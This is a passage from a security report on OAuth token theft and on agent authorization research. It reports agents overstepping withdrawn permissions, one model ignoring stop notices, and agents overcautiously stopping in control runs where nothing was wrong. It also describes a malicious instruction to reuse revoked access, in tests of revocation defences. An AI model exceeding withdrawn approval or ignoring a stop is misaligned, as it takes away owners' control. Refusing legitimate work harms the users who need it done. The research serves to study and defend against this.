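For the first three days of the last delay, Cloudflare did not know that the theft affected it. Salesforce and Salesloft told it on 23 August, the same day that Workday, another customer, learned of the problem. Cloudflare then had to search the stolen text for possible credentials. It found no suspicious use of the 104 tokens, but it could replace only credentials that it had issued. Its customers had to replace any other passwords they had pasted into a support case. Cloudflare notified them on 2 September, 16 days after the export, whereas thieves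 in the decoy tests described earlier tried AWS keys ten seconds after obtaining them.

### Klue, June 2026

Intruders have since used the same approach against other companies that connect to Salesforce. In November 2025, Salesforce revoked all tokens for Gainsight's applications after detecting unusual activity, according to TechRepublic's *Salesforce Confirms New Breach Linked to Gainsight Apps* (2025). The best-documented case involves Klue, which collects information about its customers' competitors.

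On 11 June 2026, an intruder used a GitHub personal access token to add code to the service that connects Klue to its customers' systems, according to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026). The code collected access and refresh tokens. Salesforce warned Klue of suspicious activity the next day, and Klue replaced its OAuth credentials that morning. Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) gives a slightly different order, in which Klue cut off Salesforce on 12 June and revoked all customers' credentials on 13 June. Datadog also found that the intruder used refresh tokens to keep access at only some of the victims.

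Detection took about a day instead of twelve, but the intruder still stole data. The security company Huntress (2026) lost business contacts, price quotes and sales notes, but no passwords. Klue issued a general alert on 13 June without identifying the affected customers. Three days later, Huntress employees received an email demanding contact within 48 hours, and on 22 June a group calling itself Icarus published the data. Huntress advises other victims to consider ending all active sessions as well as revoking the integration, because a session can stay active after the credential that opened it stops working, as happens on AWS.

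Huntress understands that Klue created the intruder's first credential for a trial integration and left it active after abandoning the integration. So at both Klue and Salesloft, the intruder used a long-lived GitHub token as a step towards obtaining the customers' OAuth tokens. Both companies have since stopped using personal access tokens.

### Narrower permissions

A chat agent that passes on sales leads probably doesn't need to export every support case. Cloudflare advises companies to give outside applications only the access they need, and never an administrator's account. In the Klue theft, Datadog saw some of the intruder's requests fail because the account had no permission to read the records, which is some evidence that limiting access works.

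Salesforce enforces these permissions itself, so they still apply when an intruder controls the client. But the intruder can read everything the client is allowed to read, at every customer. If Drift's job had included answering support questions, it would have needed access to the records that contained the passwords.

### Refresh tokens that work once

With refresh-token rotation, each renewal produces a new refresh token and cancels the old one. Suppose a thief copies Drift's refresh token at 12:05 and Drift is due to renew at 12:15. If the thief hasn't used the copy by then, Drift's renewal cancels it. If the thief renews at 12:10, the thief receives the new refresh token and Drift's renewal fails. Some servers treat the second use of the old token as a sign of theft and cancel the newest token too, which cuts off both parties until an administrator reconnects the application. On other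 servers, the thief keeps the access, and the only clue is an error message at Drift.

That message can have innocent causes. If a program sends two renewals at once, one of them will fail, so developers have to tell a theft from a fault in their own software.

ServiceNow notes that current OAuth security guidance recommends rotation. Salesforce introduced it in spring 2024 but left it off by default, according to Nango's *Salesforce OAuth refresh token invalid_grant*. Salesforce has since made rotation compulsory for partners whose applications have more than two customers, with a deadline of 11 May 2026. Salesforce's *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* also requires applications to use PKCE by the same date. PKCE protects the code that an application exchanges for its first tokens from interception, but it doesn't protect tokens stolen later. By that date, refresh tokens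 must also expire after 30 days without use, and Salesforce must refuse renewals from internet addresses that the partner hasn't listed.

The 30-day limit cuts off forgotten tokens but doesn't stop a thief who keeps using one, because each use restarts the 30 days. The address list would probably have done more against the Drift theft. Salesloft says all genuine Drift traffic comes from a known set of addresses, whereas the intruder used rented cloud servers and the Tor anonymity network. But the list applies only to renewals, so a stolen access token would still have worked from anywhere until it expired.

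Neither rotation nor an address list stops an intruder who controls the client. The intruder's code, like that in Klue's integration service, can read each new refresh token as it arrives and send renewals from an address on the list. The Klue theft happened a month after Salesforce's deadline, but Klue's summary doesn't include whether its application had the new controls, so we can't tell from this case how well they work.

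Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its integrations every week. The intruder was in Cloudflare's account for four and a half days, so a weekly replacement at a random time would have had about a 65% chance of interrupting the intrusion, provided the intruder couldn't also get the new secret.

### Tokens bound to a key

Drift's tokens were bearer tokens, so the intruder could use them from any computer. A sender-bound token works only for a client that can prove it holds a particular secret key.

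In DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession", the client creates a public key and a secret key, and keeps the secret key to itself. When it requests a token, it sends the public key and a statement signed with the secret key. The authorization server ties the token to a fingerprint of the public key. For each later request, the client signs a new statement that includes the time, the address it is contacting and a fingerprint of the token. The resource server checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the token.

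Mutual TLS does the same job when the two computers set up their encrypted connection. On an ordinary website, only the server proves its identity with a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching secret key. The resource server accepts the token only over a connection that uses the right certificate.

A thief who copies only the token can't use it under either method. For Drift, the benefit would have depended on where Salesloft kept the secret key. If the key had been in the same AWS environment as the tokens, the intruder could have taken both. Mandiant reports that the intruder copied secrets from environment variables, where developers often put such keys.

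A safer design keeps the key in separate hardware or a signing service that never releases it, so an intruder can't take the key and use the tokens from a rented server. But an intruder who controls the client can still have the signing service sign any request, and Salesforce will accept the result as genuine. With DPoP, they can also prepare signed statements for later use, unless the server requires each one to contain a recent value from the server.

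Binding therefore limits the intruder's access to roughly the time they control the client. That was about a day at Klue, but the intruder at Cloudflare needed less than four minutes to export the support cases.

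## Coding agents acting on approvals that no longer hold

A coding agent writes and runs programs for its user. Unlike the intruders at Salesloft and Klue, who had to steal tokens, it can exceed a temporary grant without stealing anything. It usually asks for approval before a risky action, and the software has to match that approval to what the agent does seconds or hours later. Sometimes the software allows an action that the user never approved or has since forbidden.

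Some of these mistakes happen because something, such as a file, changes after an agent checks it but before the agent uses it. Computer scientists have studied this check-to-use gap in other software since at least the 1990s. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, published the first study of it in agents driven by language models. They wrote 66 tasks in which such a change can happen, and found that three defences together lowered the share of vulnerable runs from 12% to 8%. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers and found only two mainly about this gap.

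Lilienthal and Hong studied files and data that change, while *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines approvals, which may lapse before the agent acts or may never have covered the action.

### Seventeen flaws in working products

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, which software makers publish about flaws they have fixed. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands on several of its owner's computers. Two concern Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and two concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In each case, after a person or policy had approved one action, the product could take a different one with lasting effects.

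In five of the 17 flaws, the approval was sound at first, but a fact it relied on changed before the agent acted. In one of them, when a user let OpenClaw run a script, OpenClaw recorded the command and the file's name but not the file's contents. If someone rewrote the file afterwards, OpenClaw ran the new contents under the old approval. According to *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026), an entry in GitLab's database of software flaws, the maintainers released a first fix on 7 March 2026 that tied the approval to the script's contents. The next day they found that it missed two kinds of script, and they completed the fix on 9 March.

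Cursor had a similar flaw with outside tools, which a shared project can list in its settings. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) explains that once a user had accepted a tool, someone else could edit its entry to run a different command, and Cursor didn't ask again. In another OpenClaw case, recorded in GitLab's *CVE-2026-35648* (2026), actions waited in a queue, and OpenClaw didn't recheck them if the owner tightened the rules in the meantime. OpenClaw now checks each action when delivering it to the computer that will run it. Santos-Grueiro notes that the action happens after this check, so a smaller gap may remain.

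In the other 12 cases nothing had to change, because the approval never covered what the agent ran. For example, OpenClaw didn't record which computer an owner had approved a command for, so the approval could also be used on another of the owner's computers, according to OSV's *GHSA-6x2m-hqfw-hvpj* (2026). A cleanup command that is harmless on a test machine could do serious damage on one that holds customer records. The fix stores the computer's identity with the approval and refuses to run the command on a different one.

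Claude Code had a flaw of this kind in how it decided whether to trust a folder. NVD's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) describes how a malicious project could pass for a folder the user had already trusted, so that Claude Code ran the project's commands without first asking the user as it usually would. The attacker had to know or guess the location of a trusted folder. In two other cases, one in Cursor and one in OpenClaw, the user approved a command after seeing only part of it.

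Shorter approvals would help with the five flaws that depend on a change, by leaving less time for the change to happen. They would not help with the other 12 because, for example, an approval that works on the wrong computer still fails even if it lasts only one second. This division fits the vendors' own labels, which class four of the five flaws and none of the 12 as check-to-use races.

Seventeen advisories can't show how often agents overstep their approvals. Most come from one product, perhaps because more researchers examine it or because its maintainers publish more of what they find. Santos-Grueiro also chose which advisories to include, leaving out four ambiguous ones, and judged what had gone wrong in each. As a check, an AI agent classified 12 of the advisories using the same rules and agreed with Santos-Grueiro about the missing safeguard in 11.

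### Frameworks that don't check again

Many developers build agents with ready-made frameworks, some of which have the same gap. LangChain, one of the most popular, can pause an agent until a person approves its next action, but version 1.4.4 doesn't recheck the approval rules or the outside facts when the action runs. The developer kit for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, runs every pending action once a person confirms.

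Santos-Grueiro tested LangChain with five models that edited records in a ticket service. LangChain showed the reviewer a ticket as it stood when the model asked to edit it. The ticket's owner then changed something that the approval depended on, and the reviewer approved the edit after that change. LangChain applied all 28 of these edits. Better models wouldn't have helped, because LangChain gave the model no turn between the change and the edit. With an extra check, LangChain refused all 28.

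Another LangChain test involved no outside interference. Each model put two edits to the same ticket into one request, and the reviewer approved both while the ticket was at version 7. The first edit produced version 8, which the second approval didn't cover, but LangChain applied the second edit anyway. A reviewer who approves two edits together may well want both, so this result depends on the test's strict policy that any change to a ticket cancels earlier approvals for it.

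Some products already address part of this problem. OpenAI's Agents SDK ties an approval to a particular request and its contents, and according to its documentation, Claude Code rechecks where a file path leads when it opens the file. Santos-Grueiro points out that each covers only one kind of mismatch. Software without AI has the same problem. Jenkins, a widely used build server, had a flaw in 2024 that let it rerun a script after an administrator had withdrawn approval.

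### When permission changes during a task

An agent could make up for a weak framework by noticing that its permission has ended. To test whether agents notice, Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks in which they read records, prepared a change and wrote it to a service. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions it was based on still held. Partway through, the owner of the records either withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions, for instance by updating the record to a new version.

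Each task had two versions with different interruptions, so each model faced 36 interrupted runs in each of three conditions. In the first, the agent received no signal. In the second, a factual notice of the change arrived with the result of the agent's preparation. In the third, the agent received no notice but had a tool for checking its approval status. The table shows how many runs ended with the task complete and the change unauthorized.

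| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5, answered runs only | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's figures are lower partly because Anthropic's service refused 107 of the model's 288 runs across the whole study. The service classified these runs as cybersecurity, a category that also catches harmless security work. It refused every run of three tasks and none of six others, so the answered runs are not a fair sample of the 18 tasks, and Fable's rates aren't directly comparable with the other models'.

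The high numbers in the first column are partly unavoidable. In 22 of the 36 interrupted runs, the agent could not have discovered the change, so finishing the task was bound to be unauthorized. In the other 14, rereading the record would have revealed the change, but every model missed it more than half the time: GPT finished the task without authorization in eight of these runs, Sonnet in nine, Qwen in 11, Gemma in 13, and Fable in six of the 11 it answered.

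A notice greatly reduced unauthorized completions. Because models' behavior varies between runs, Santos-Grueiro also compared pairs of runs in which the model had done exactly the same things up to the change. Unauthorized completions fell from 29 to none in 34 pairs for Sonnet, from 17 to none in 20 pairs for GPT, and from 32 to eight in 32 pairs for Gemma. These drops are too large and consistent to be chance.

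Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice happened because it sent the final change together with the preparation, before a notice could arrive. Developers often encourage agents to group steps to save time, but an agent that does so has fewer chances to learn that something has changed.

The status tool made a large difference only for GPT, which checked its approval after the change in 34 of 36 runs. Sonnet checked in 12 runs and improved somewhat. Gemma checked in six, Qwen in none, and Fable in 13 of its 27 answered runs. A company that gives its agents such a tool would have to confirm that they use it. Even a check moments before the change can miss a later withdrawal.

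The samples are small, so Sonnet's true failure rate could be nearly 10% even though it had no failures in 36 runs. Each model ran each invented task only once per condition. The prompt also stated the rule about approval, which a company's own prompt might not do, and agents without that rule might give less weight to a notice.

### Notices that agents ignore

Agents that had no such rule did worse in another experiment, though they also used older models. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) asked agents to check a server's health and, halfway through, sent them a notice to stop. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini carried on in all 40 runs. When the notice appeared in the output of a command, neither model mentioned it. When it appeared in the conversation, they mentioned it every time but still finished the job. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of its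 runs.

The notices in Santos-Grueiro's study also arrived in a tool's output, and GPT, Sonnet and Fable almost always acted on them. Those models were newer and their instructions made the notice relevant, but the two experiments can't separate the effects of these differences. Munirathinam also tried a program outside the model that ended the run as soon as the notice appeared. It worked in all 120 runs, across six models.

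Warnings can also make an agent too cautious. In a separate test, Santos-Grueiro gave models a validation result for a prepared change and allowed them only to go ahead or stop. Qwen went ahead in 207 of 215 runs in which the result said a required fact was out of date. GPT did so in only four. But it also stopped in all 54 control runs, where nothing was wrong, rather than go ahead without another check, which the test didn't allow. Sonnet and Gemma never went ahead after a warning, but stopped in more than half of the control runs. One of the two options was named "safe_commit", which may have influenced the models' choices. Still, people would soon look for a way around an agent that refused this much legitimate work.

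### Good work without permission

An agent that ignores a withdrawn permission can still look successful, because most tests check only the result. Santos-Grueiro took three shop tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, and added a permission that could end partway through. The tasks were changing an address, returning goods and cancelling an order.

When the permission ended immediately before the first change, GPT, Sonnet, Fable and Gemma all made the change in all three tasks. The benchmark's official scoring program gave all 12 runs full marks. Qwen rarely completed these tasks, but it made one unauthorized change and also got full marks. The program compares the final database with the correct one and has no record of permissions. This is reasonable for the original tasks, which don't involve permissions, but a company choosing an agent by these scores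 couldn't tell which agents respect a withdrawal. When a status query revealed the withdrawal before the change, every model that saw it did not change the data.

Results were similar for coding. The five models used OpenHands to fix two old bugs in Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages, then test the code and publish it. One grant allowed them to publish to production, where real users would get the code, and another allowed them to publish to staging, a trial environment. In some runs, the release service silently withdrew the production grant after the agent had read it.

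In 12 of those runs, with GPT, Sonnet and Fable, the service checked only that the code repository hadn't changed unexpectedly, and it published all 12 releases despite the withdrawal. When the service also checked the grant as part of publishing, it blocked every release whose grant was no longer valid and accepted all 12 whose grant was still valid. All of these models' code passed its tests, including the code in releases that nobody had permission to publish.

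The agents' behavior after a refusal is encouraging. Their instructions were to use staging if they lost production approval, and they did so in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. None had checked the status of the grant before trying to publish, although the instructions included a command for doing so. Qwen and Gemma mostly ran out of steps or made errors before publishing anything, so there is little evidence of how they handle a refusal.

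After some refusals in the 18-task study, the agent still had a permitted way to proceed, such as getting fresh evidence for an approval that was still valid. Of 42 such cases, GPT found the permitted route in 30, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. Fable found it in all 29 cases where Anthropic's service returned a response.

### One check at the moment of the change

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is commit-time authorization. To commit a change, in the sense that databases use the word, is to make it permanent. At that moment, the service must have one complete and current justification for exactly this change. The justification includes:

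- a grant that is still in force
- the facts that the approval relied on, if they are still true
- proof that any earlier steps the change depends on are complete
- a match between the approved change and the one about to happen
- confirmation that this agent, or this branch of its work, may still make the change

A program called CommitGate gathers this evidence and picks a justification that passes every test. The service that holds the data then repeats the check and makes the change in one indivisible step. A database can do this by locking the relevant records, so that a withdrawal can take effect only before the check or after the change.

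Rechecking the approval just before the change is simpler, but the approval can still end between the recheck and the change. For example, an agent could confirm its approval at 10:05:00, the owner could withdraw it a second later, and the change, now unauthorized, could arrive a second after that. Santos-Grueiro ran 12 unauthorized cases on three small systems that handled browser accounts, tickets and code branches. Rechecking the record let nine of them through, including all three in which the permission ended between the recheck and the change. The indivisible check stopped all 12 and let every legitimate change through.

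That perfect score follows from the design, because the same rule blocked the changes and decided which ones counted as unauthorized. The test therefore shows that the software does what its author intended, but not that the rule captures what a real owner wants. The three systems did just as well without CommitGate when they made the full check themselves. CommitGate mainly adds an earlier refusal, a report of which evidence is missing, and a way to choose between several approvals.

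In *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, Shu (2026) tested a similar design and measured what happens when a service checks only part of the justification. In 4,403 cases, a change after approval made the action invalid. Checking only at the time of approval let all of these actions through. When the service confirmed only that the action was still the one approved, 61% got through, and when it confirmed only that the permission was current, 39% did. Checking both blocked every invalid action and allowed all 5,899 valid ones. Shu created both the design and the test, so the results are better evidence that both checks are necessary than that the design would work elsewhere.

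### Two approvals that can't be combined

The word "one" in "one complete justification" matters when an agent holds several approvals for similar changes. Suppose a manager gives approval 3 for a change to a support ticket at version 7. A colleague then edits the ticket, which becomes version 8. The manager gives approval 4 for the same change to version 8, then revokes approval 4. Approval 3 is still in force, but it applies only to version 7, so nobody has permission to change the ticket at version 8.

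| | Is the approval in force? | Does it match the ticket, now at version 8? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, it is for version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No, the manager revoked it | Yes |

A service that checks each condition separately could make an unauthorized change. It checks whether the agent has an approval in force and finds approval 3. It then checks whether the evidence matches the current ticket and finds the record that came with approval 4. Both checks pass, so the service makes a change that neither approval allows.

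CommitGate avoids this by requiring every piece of evidence to carry the same identifier, so it can't combine the grant from approval 3 with the version record from approval 4. When Santos-Grueiro removed this check in a test of a similar case, the software made the unauthorized change. If the manager had left approval 4 in force, approval 4 alone would authorize the change, even though approval 3 is outdated.

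This mistake appears only in constructed examples, and none of the 17 advisories involves it. It becomes more likely when several people or programs can approve the same work. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) sets a similar rule for agents, requiring one live lease (a grant with a limited scope) to cover a whole action. But these leases don't record the facts an approval relied on, so the rule alone wouldn't detect that the ticket had moved to version 8.

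*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) treats such facts as part of the approval. In its example, someone approves payment of an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor. The invoice hasn't changed, but the approval no longer authorizes the payment.

### When approvals and data are in different places

A lock on the ticket database prevents changes to the ticket, but the approval may be in another company's system, where the manager can withdraw it at any time. Santos-Grueiro handles this case with a single-use reservation. The approval service checks that the approval is valid and then issues a short-lived permit for one exact change to one version of the ticket. The ticket service makes the change and uses up the permit in the same step, so any later attempt to use the permit is refused.

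A reservation is a derived credential, and it can outlive the approval that produced it. If the manager withdraws the approval after the approval service has issued the reservation, the change can still go through until the reservation expires. Santos-Grueiro proved a limit on how long that can take. If τ is the reservation's lifetime and ε is the largest error in either service's clock, then:

latest possible use = time of issue + τ + 2ε

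The clock error counts twice because the approval service and the ticket service each use their own clock. If the approval service's clock is fast by ε, it writes an expiry time that is ε too late. If the ticket service's clock is also slow by ε, it reaches that time another ε late. With a one-second lifetime and clocks accurate to a millisecond, the last possible use is 1.002 seconds after issue.

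A self-contained access token involves the same compromise, because nobody can recall it before it expires. However, a stolen token may work for an hour on everything its holder can reach, whereas a reservation permits a single change and lasts perhaps a second. An owner who can't accept even that delay needs reservations that the approval service can revoke, or a way for the two services to complete the change together. Santos-Grueiro tested a withdrawal during a reservation's lifetime only in a simulation with artificial clock ticks. The permit worked until it expired, as the formula predicts.

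Very short lifetimes also cause failures. In one test, 16 workers sent their requests through a single program, which typically took 342 milliseconds to use a reservation after receiving it. Almost no requests finished within a 100-millisecond limit. When each worker had its own program, more than 95% of requests finished within that limit, and nearly all finished within 300 milliseconds.

Longer reservations don't help when many agents try to change the same record. With 16 workers and one ticket, only one change in 16 succeeded at almost every reservation lifetime tested. Each reservation named the current version of the ticket, so the first change made the other 15 invalid. Software can request new approvals quickly, but a person who had to approve the other 15 again might stop reading the requests.

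CommitGate typically took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than a simpler program that made the same checks. Checking, issuing a reservation and using it took about 47 to 57 milliseconds in total, most of it spent on the reservation. This delay would hardly slow an agent that takes several seconds to choose its next step.

### What the guarantee depends on

Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that no unauthorized change can get through under certain conditions. The proof covers a model of the system, not the Python services that ran the experiments. It also assumes that every protected change goes through the check. An agent with a database password that lets it write to the records directly can bypass the check. Work that the agent has already handed to another system may also bypass it.

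The issuers of approvals must also be trustworthy. An intruder who controlled the approval service could issue a genuine-looking approval for any change, much as Mollema's actor tokens let their holder impersonate any user. The service must also give each approval its own identifier. If approvals 3 and 4 in the ticket example shared one, CommitGate could not tell their evidence apart.

The policy's author also has to decide which facts matter. In three of the 17 advisories, including the one about the rewritten script, commit-time authorization would have helped only if the author had listed the relevant fact. Rashidi found that every enforcement method in the survey assumes an honest policy author and none deals with the author's mistakes. A policy can also be too strict. In one LangChain test, the policy cancelled an approval whenever any part of the ticket changed, so the service refused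 edits because of a change to a field the agent had never read.

Shu's test of 2,560 attacks shows how much depends on the list of facts. The attacks came from a suite that Zheng and Yang published with their own design, *CONTINUITY* (2026), which also tracks where an agent's data came from as it passes between programs. *CONTINUITY* stopped every attack. Shu's design let through 25%, and "CommitGuard", Shu's imitation of commit-time authorization, let through 44.5%.

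Santos-Grueiro replies that the imitation used a different policy and final check, and that the suite tests conditions that commit-time authorization doesn't claim to cover. That seems fair, since Zheng and Yang wrote the suite and their design covers everything in it. But the attacks that got through would still do harm, and an owner who adopts one of these designs needs to know which facts it doesn't check.

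The strongest results also come from services that can check a permission and make a change in one step, such as a ticket database or a code repository. Most of the 17 advisories, however, involve commands on a user's own computer. An ordinary computer has no lock that covers an approval, the contents of a script and everything the script will do. OpenClaw now compares a script with the approved copy before running it, which prevents the attack in the advisory. But a script can start other programs that the user who approved it may not know about.

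## Delegated work that continues after access is withdrawn

An approval can match an agent's action exactly and still last too long. A coding agent may need a file for only ten minutes, but if its permission lasts for the whole task, it can change that file all afternoon. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a program that withdraws such permissions as each part of the task ends.

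Withdrawing a permission is harder once the agent has handed work to a queue, another company's service or another agent, because that work can continue after the permission is gone.

### Access for one part of a task

Santos-Grueiro's program, PORTICO, sits between a coding agent and its tools. Before the task starts, someone writes a contract that lists what the agent may use from the beginning, what it may request later, which events end those later permissions, and what it may never do.

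In the paper's main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one file of a Python program and carry the setting through to a second file. At first it can use only the first file, that file's test and the command that runs the test. The contract lets it request the second file, but a file of packaging notes is off limits. The work goes as follows:

1. The agent tries to read the packaging notes, and PORTICO refuses.
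2. The agent requests the second file. The contract allows this, so PORTICO issues one handle for reading the file and another for writing to it.
3. The agent uses the handles to read and edit the file.
4. The tests pass, and PORTICO cancels both handles.
5. The agent tries an old handle again, and PORTICO refuses before anything happens to the file.

As with OAuth handles, PORTICO looks up a handle each time the agent uses it, so a revocation takes effect at the next request. The agent may remember the file's name, but it can't open the file with the name alone.

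The agent also can't extend its access by claiming that it needs more time. PORTICO ends or reopens a permission only after an event from a trusted source, such as a test that PORTICO launched, a new step in the workflow software or a decision by a logged-in person.

To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro built a second system that issued the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. In each of ten runs, both systems completed the task and kept the agent within its scope. When the agent tried to reread a file after the relevant part of the task had ended, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the other system allowed all ten.

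The refusals were expected, because the systems differed only in whether they revoked access. The systems' equal task success is more informative, since it shows that an agent can still finish its work when its permissions end early.

The systems differed in the same way on actions with lasting effects, which may do more harm than rereading a file. In six other cases, a Qwen model used a handle once and then received a malicious instruction to use it again after the permission should have ended. The instructions were to change a file, alter a code repository's settings or history, or send data to a stand-in network address. The system without revocation carried out all six actions, and PORTICO carried out none. Santos-Grueiro designed these cases to test the mechanism, so they don't show how often an agent would reuse old access in ordinary work.

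PORTICO did reduce task success in an additional set of 42 runs on real Python projects. Agents completed the task in 31 runs with PORTICO and in all 42 without revocation. Some contracts ended a permission too early or gave the agent no way to get it back, and some models didn't ask for a new one. The contract's author has to predict when the agent will need a file again, much as a token's issuer has to guess how long the token should last.

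In a set of 37 coding tasks, many of which needed extra files, agents limited to their starting permissions succeeded in 21% of runs. With the full version of PORTICO, which includes temporary grants, they succeeded in 87%. Agents given a fixed list of permitted tools and files succeeded in 97%, but they went outside the task's scope in about 8% of runs.

PORTICO also removes cancelled handles and most forbidden options from the list of actions shown to the model. It is unclear whether this helps. In one test, agents shown a broader list made 84 forbidden requests, compared with 67 under PORTICO, but a smaller test gave the opposite result. PORTICO's rules blocked all of these requests, so refusing them seems to matter more than hiding the options.

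PORTICO can't cancel a call it has already allowed. If a permission ends while the call is still running, its change can go through unless the software checks the handle again when the change takes effect. The experiments avoided this problem by handling one request at a time, but agents that send work to other computers can't avoid it as easily.

### An order that survives the shutdown

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an abstract example of how work can continue after a shutdown appears to have succeeded. Suppose a sales department's agent is buying laptops. It asks a supplier to reserve 200, then queues a message for a remote worker, a program that will confirm the order. The department changes its mind and tells the controller, the program that manages the agent, to stop the purchase.

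The controller sends a cancellation and receives a receipt. It revokes the agent's token and sees the agent's process exit. A minute later, the remote worker takes the message from the queue and orders the laptops.

All three signs that the agent had stopped were accurate. The receipt confirmed that the cancellation had arrived, the revocation made one token useless, and the exit ended one process. But the queue had already accepted the message, and the worker could confirm the order without the agent's token. The agent did what the department had asked, but the department withdrew its permission too late to stop the message.

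### Why cutting off everything is also wrong

The controller could instead shut down everything the agent had used, including the remote worker. But in Zhu and Wang's example, the worker has a second, valid source of authority. If it also places orders for the finance department, for example, shutting it down would stop those orders even though finance hasn't withdrawn its authorization.

Letting the worker continue is no better, because it could complete the sales order as if finance's permission covered it. The software has to decide job by job, using a record of the permission each job relied on.

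If the laptop order relied only on approval from sales, it must stop. If finance had independently approved the same order, it can continue, but only after the software makes a new decision that finance's approval is current and sufficient. The software then replaces the sales approval with finance's in one step, without changing the order. If company rules required approval from both departments, the order must stop.

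### Ending one authority across many services

Zhu and Wang call their goal "root-scoped quiescence". A root is an original source of authority, such as the sales department's grant. It reaches quiescence when it can no longer cause a new effect at any service on an agreed list and the controller has accounted for the work already under way. Other roots, such as finance's, stay active. The protocol works in this order:

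1. **End the old authority.** Every grant has a version number. A central record marks the current version of the sales grant as retired and moves to the next number.
2. **Stop new grants under it.** From that moment, the issuer refuses to create, pass on or widen any permission that relies on the retired version.
3. **Block it at each service.** The queue, the supplier's ordering system and every other service on the list start refusing requests that rely on the retired version.
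4. **Account for messages in transit.** The controller matches every message sent under the old authority with a record that a service accepted it, a service refused it or it expired.
5. **Give an answer.** The result is yes, no or cannot tell.

Between the first step and the third, a service that hasn't yet set up its block may still accept the laptop order. The protocol allows this but requires a receipt that describes the order and shows that the service accepted it before setting up the block. Each service uses its own log to check which event came first, so the companies don't have to agree on the exact time.

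The fourth step is necessary because two services can both correctly report that they have no work left while a message is still travelling between them. Comparing the number of messages sent with the number received isn't enough either, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out. The protocol therefore gives each message its own identifier.

The answer is no if the controller has evidence of any remaining job that relies on the old authority, even if other evidence is missing. Otherwise, it is "cannot tell" if a service is unreachable or can't provide the necessary evidence. Neither answer becomes yes just because time has passed.

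Zhu and Wang prove that the third answer, "cannot tell", is unavoidable for some services. A supplier that can neither list its pending jobs nor block old ones looks the same to an outside observer whether it has no jobs left or has one that will run tomorrow. An observer who answers yes will therefore sometimes be wrong, while one who never answers yes will sometimes miss a complete shutdown. A single such supplier can keep the answer at "cannot tell" indefinitely.

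A block doesn't cancel orders the supplier has already accepted. If the supplier accepted the laptop order before its block took effect, someone with current permission has to cancel the order or return it.

### Seventeen tests without a real service

Zhu and Wang wrote a program that follows the protocol and tested it in 17 cases. In five of them, they compared three ways of stopping an effect that a worker had already scheduled. In all five, the worker acknowledged a cancellation and then attempted the effect anyway.

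| What the controller did | Late effects accepted |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the work | 2 of 2 |
| Cancelled the work and ended the old authority | 1 of 1 |
| Cancelled the work, ended the old authority and blocked it at the service | 0 of 2 |

The scheduled effect was the same each time, so the block must have caused the refusals. The block also held when the program restarted after setting it up, and when a second process tried to act on an outdated copy of the records.

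The program produced the expected outcome in all 17 cases. It returned "cannot tell" when a service gave no evidence or had no block, and "no" when a job or message was still open. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had falsified and then made to look consistent.

The tests used entries in a local file instead of real providers' services. The effects were harmless records, and the program sent no network requests. Zhu and Wang also chose the cases and defined the correct outcomes. The tests therefore show that the program follows the protocol, but not that a real provider or queue could carry out the steps the protocol requires of it.

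Every service has to block the old authority, list what it has already accepted and sign its evidence, which may be the hardest requirement to meet. Even in Microsoft's Entra, where one company controls the services, ERNW found that most of them showed no sign of supporting much simpler revocation notices. The guarantee also depends on a complete list of services. If the agent can order laptops through a supplier that nobody listed, the guarantee doesn't cover that order.

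### Long chains of delegation

Agents can also pass permissions to other agents, which may pass them on. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) describes a user who gives an agent called Atlas $5,000 to plan a trip to Paris. Atlas gives a flight agent, Skyway, a token that lets it reserve seats worth up to $1,500, and gives other agents tokens for hotels, restaurants and local transport.

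Each token identifies the one above it, so an airline can follow the chain back to the user before accepting a booking and confirm that no agent passed on more access than it had received. If the user revokes Atlas's token as an emergency stop, a service that checks the chain will also refuse Skyway, so the user doesn't have to find and revoke each agent's token.

This only works if the service looks up whether each token is still valid instead of treating it as self-contained. Subramanian and Sengupta think the delay from these lookups is usually acceptable.

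The alternative is to use short-lived tokens and stop renewing them when access should end. Zhu and Wang note that this also limits how long an agent keeps its authority if its controller disappears, when there may be nobody left to revoke it.

A rough calculation shows when each method costs less. Suppose an agent is at the end of a chain of d tokens and makes r requests a minute. If services look up every token at every request, and each token would otherwise need renewal every L minutes, then:

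lookups per minute = r × d

renewals per minute = d ÷ L

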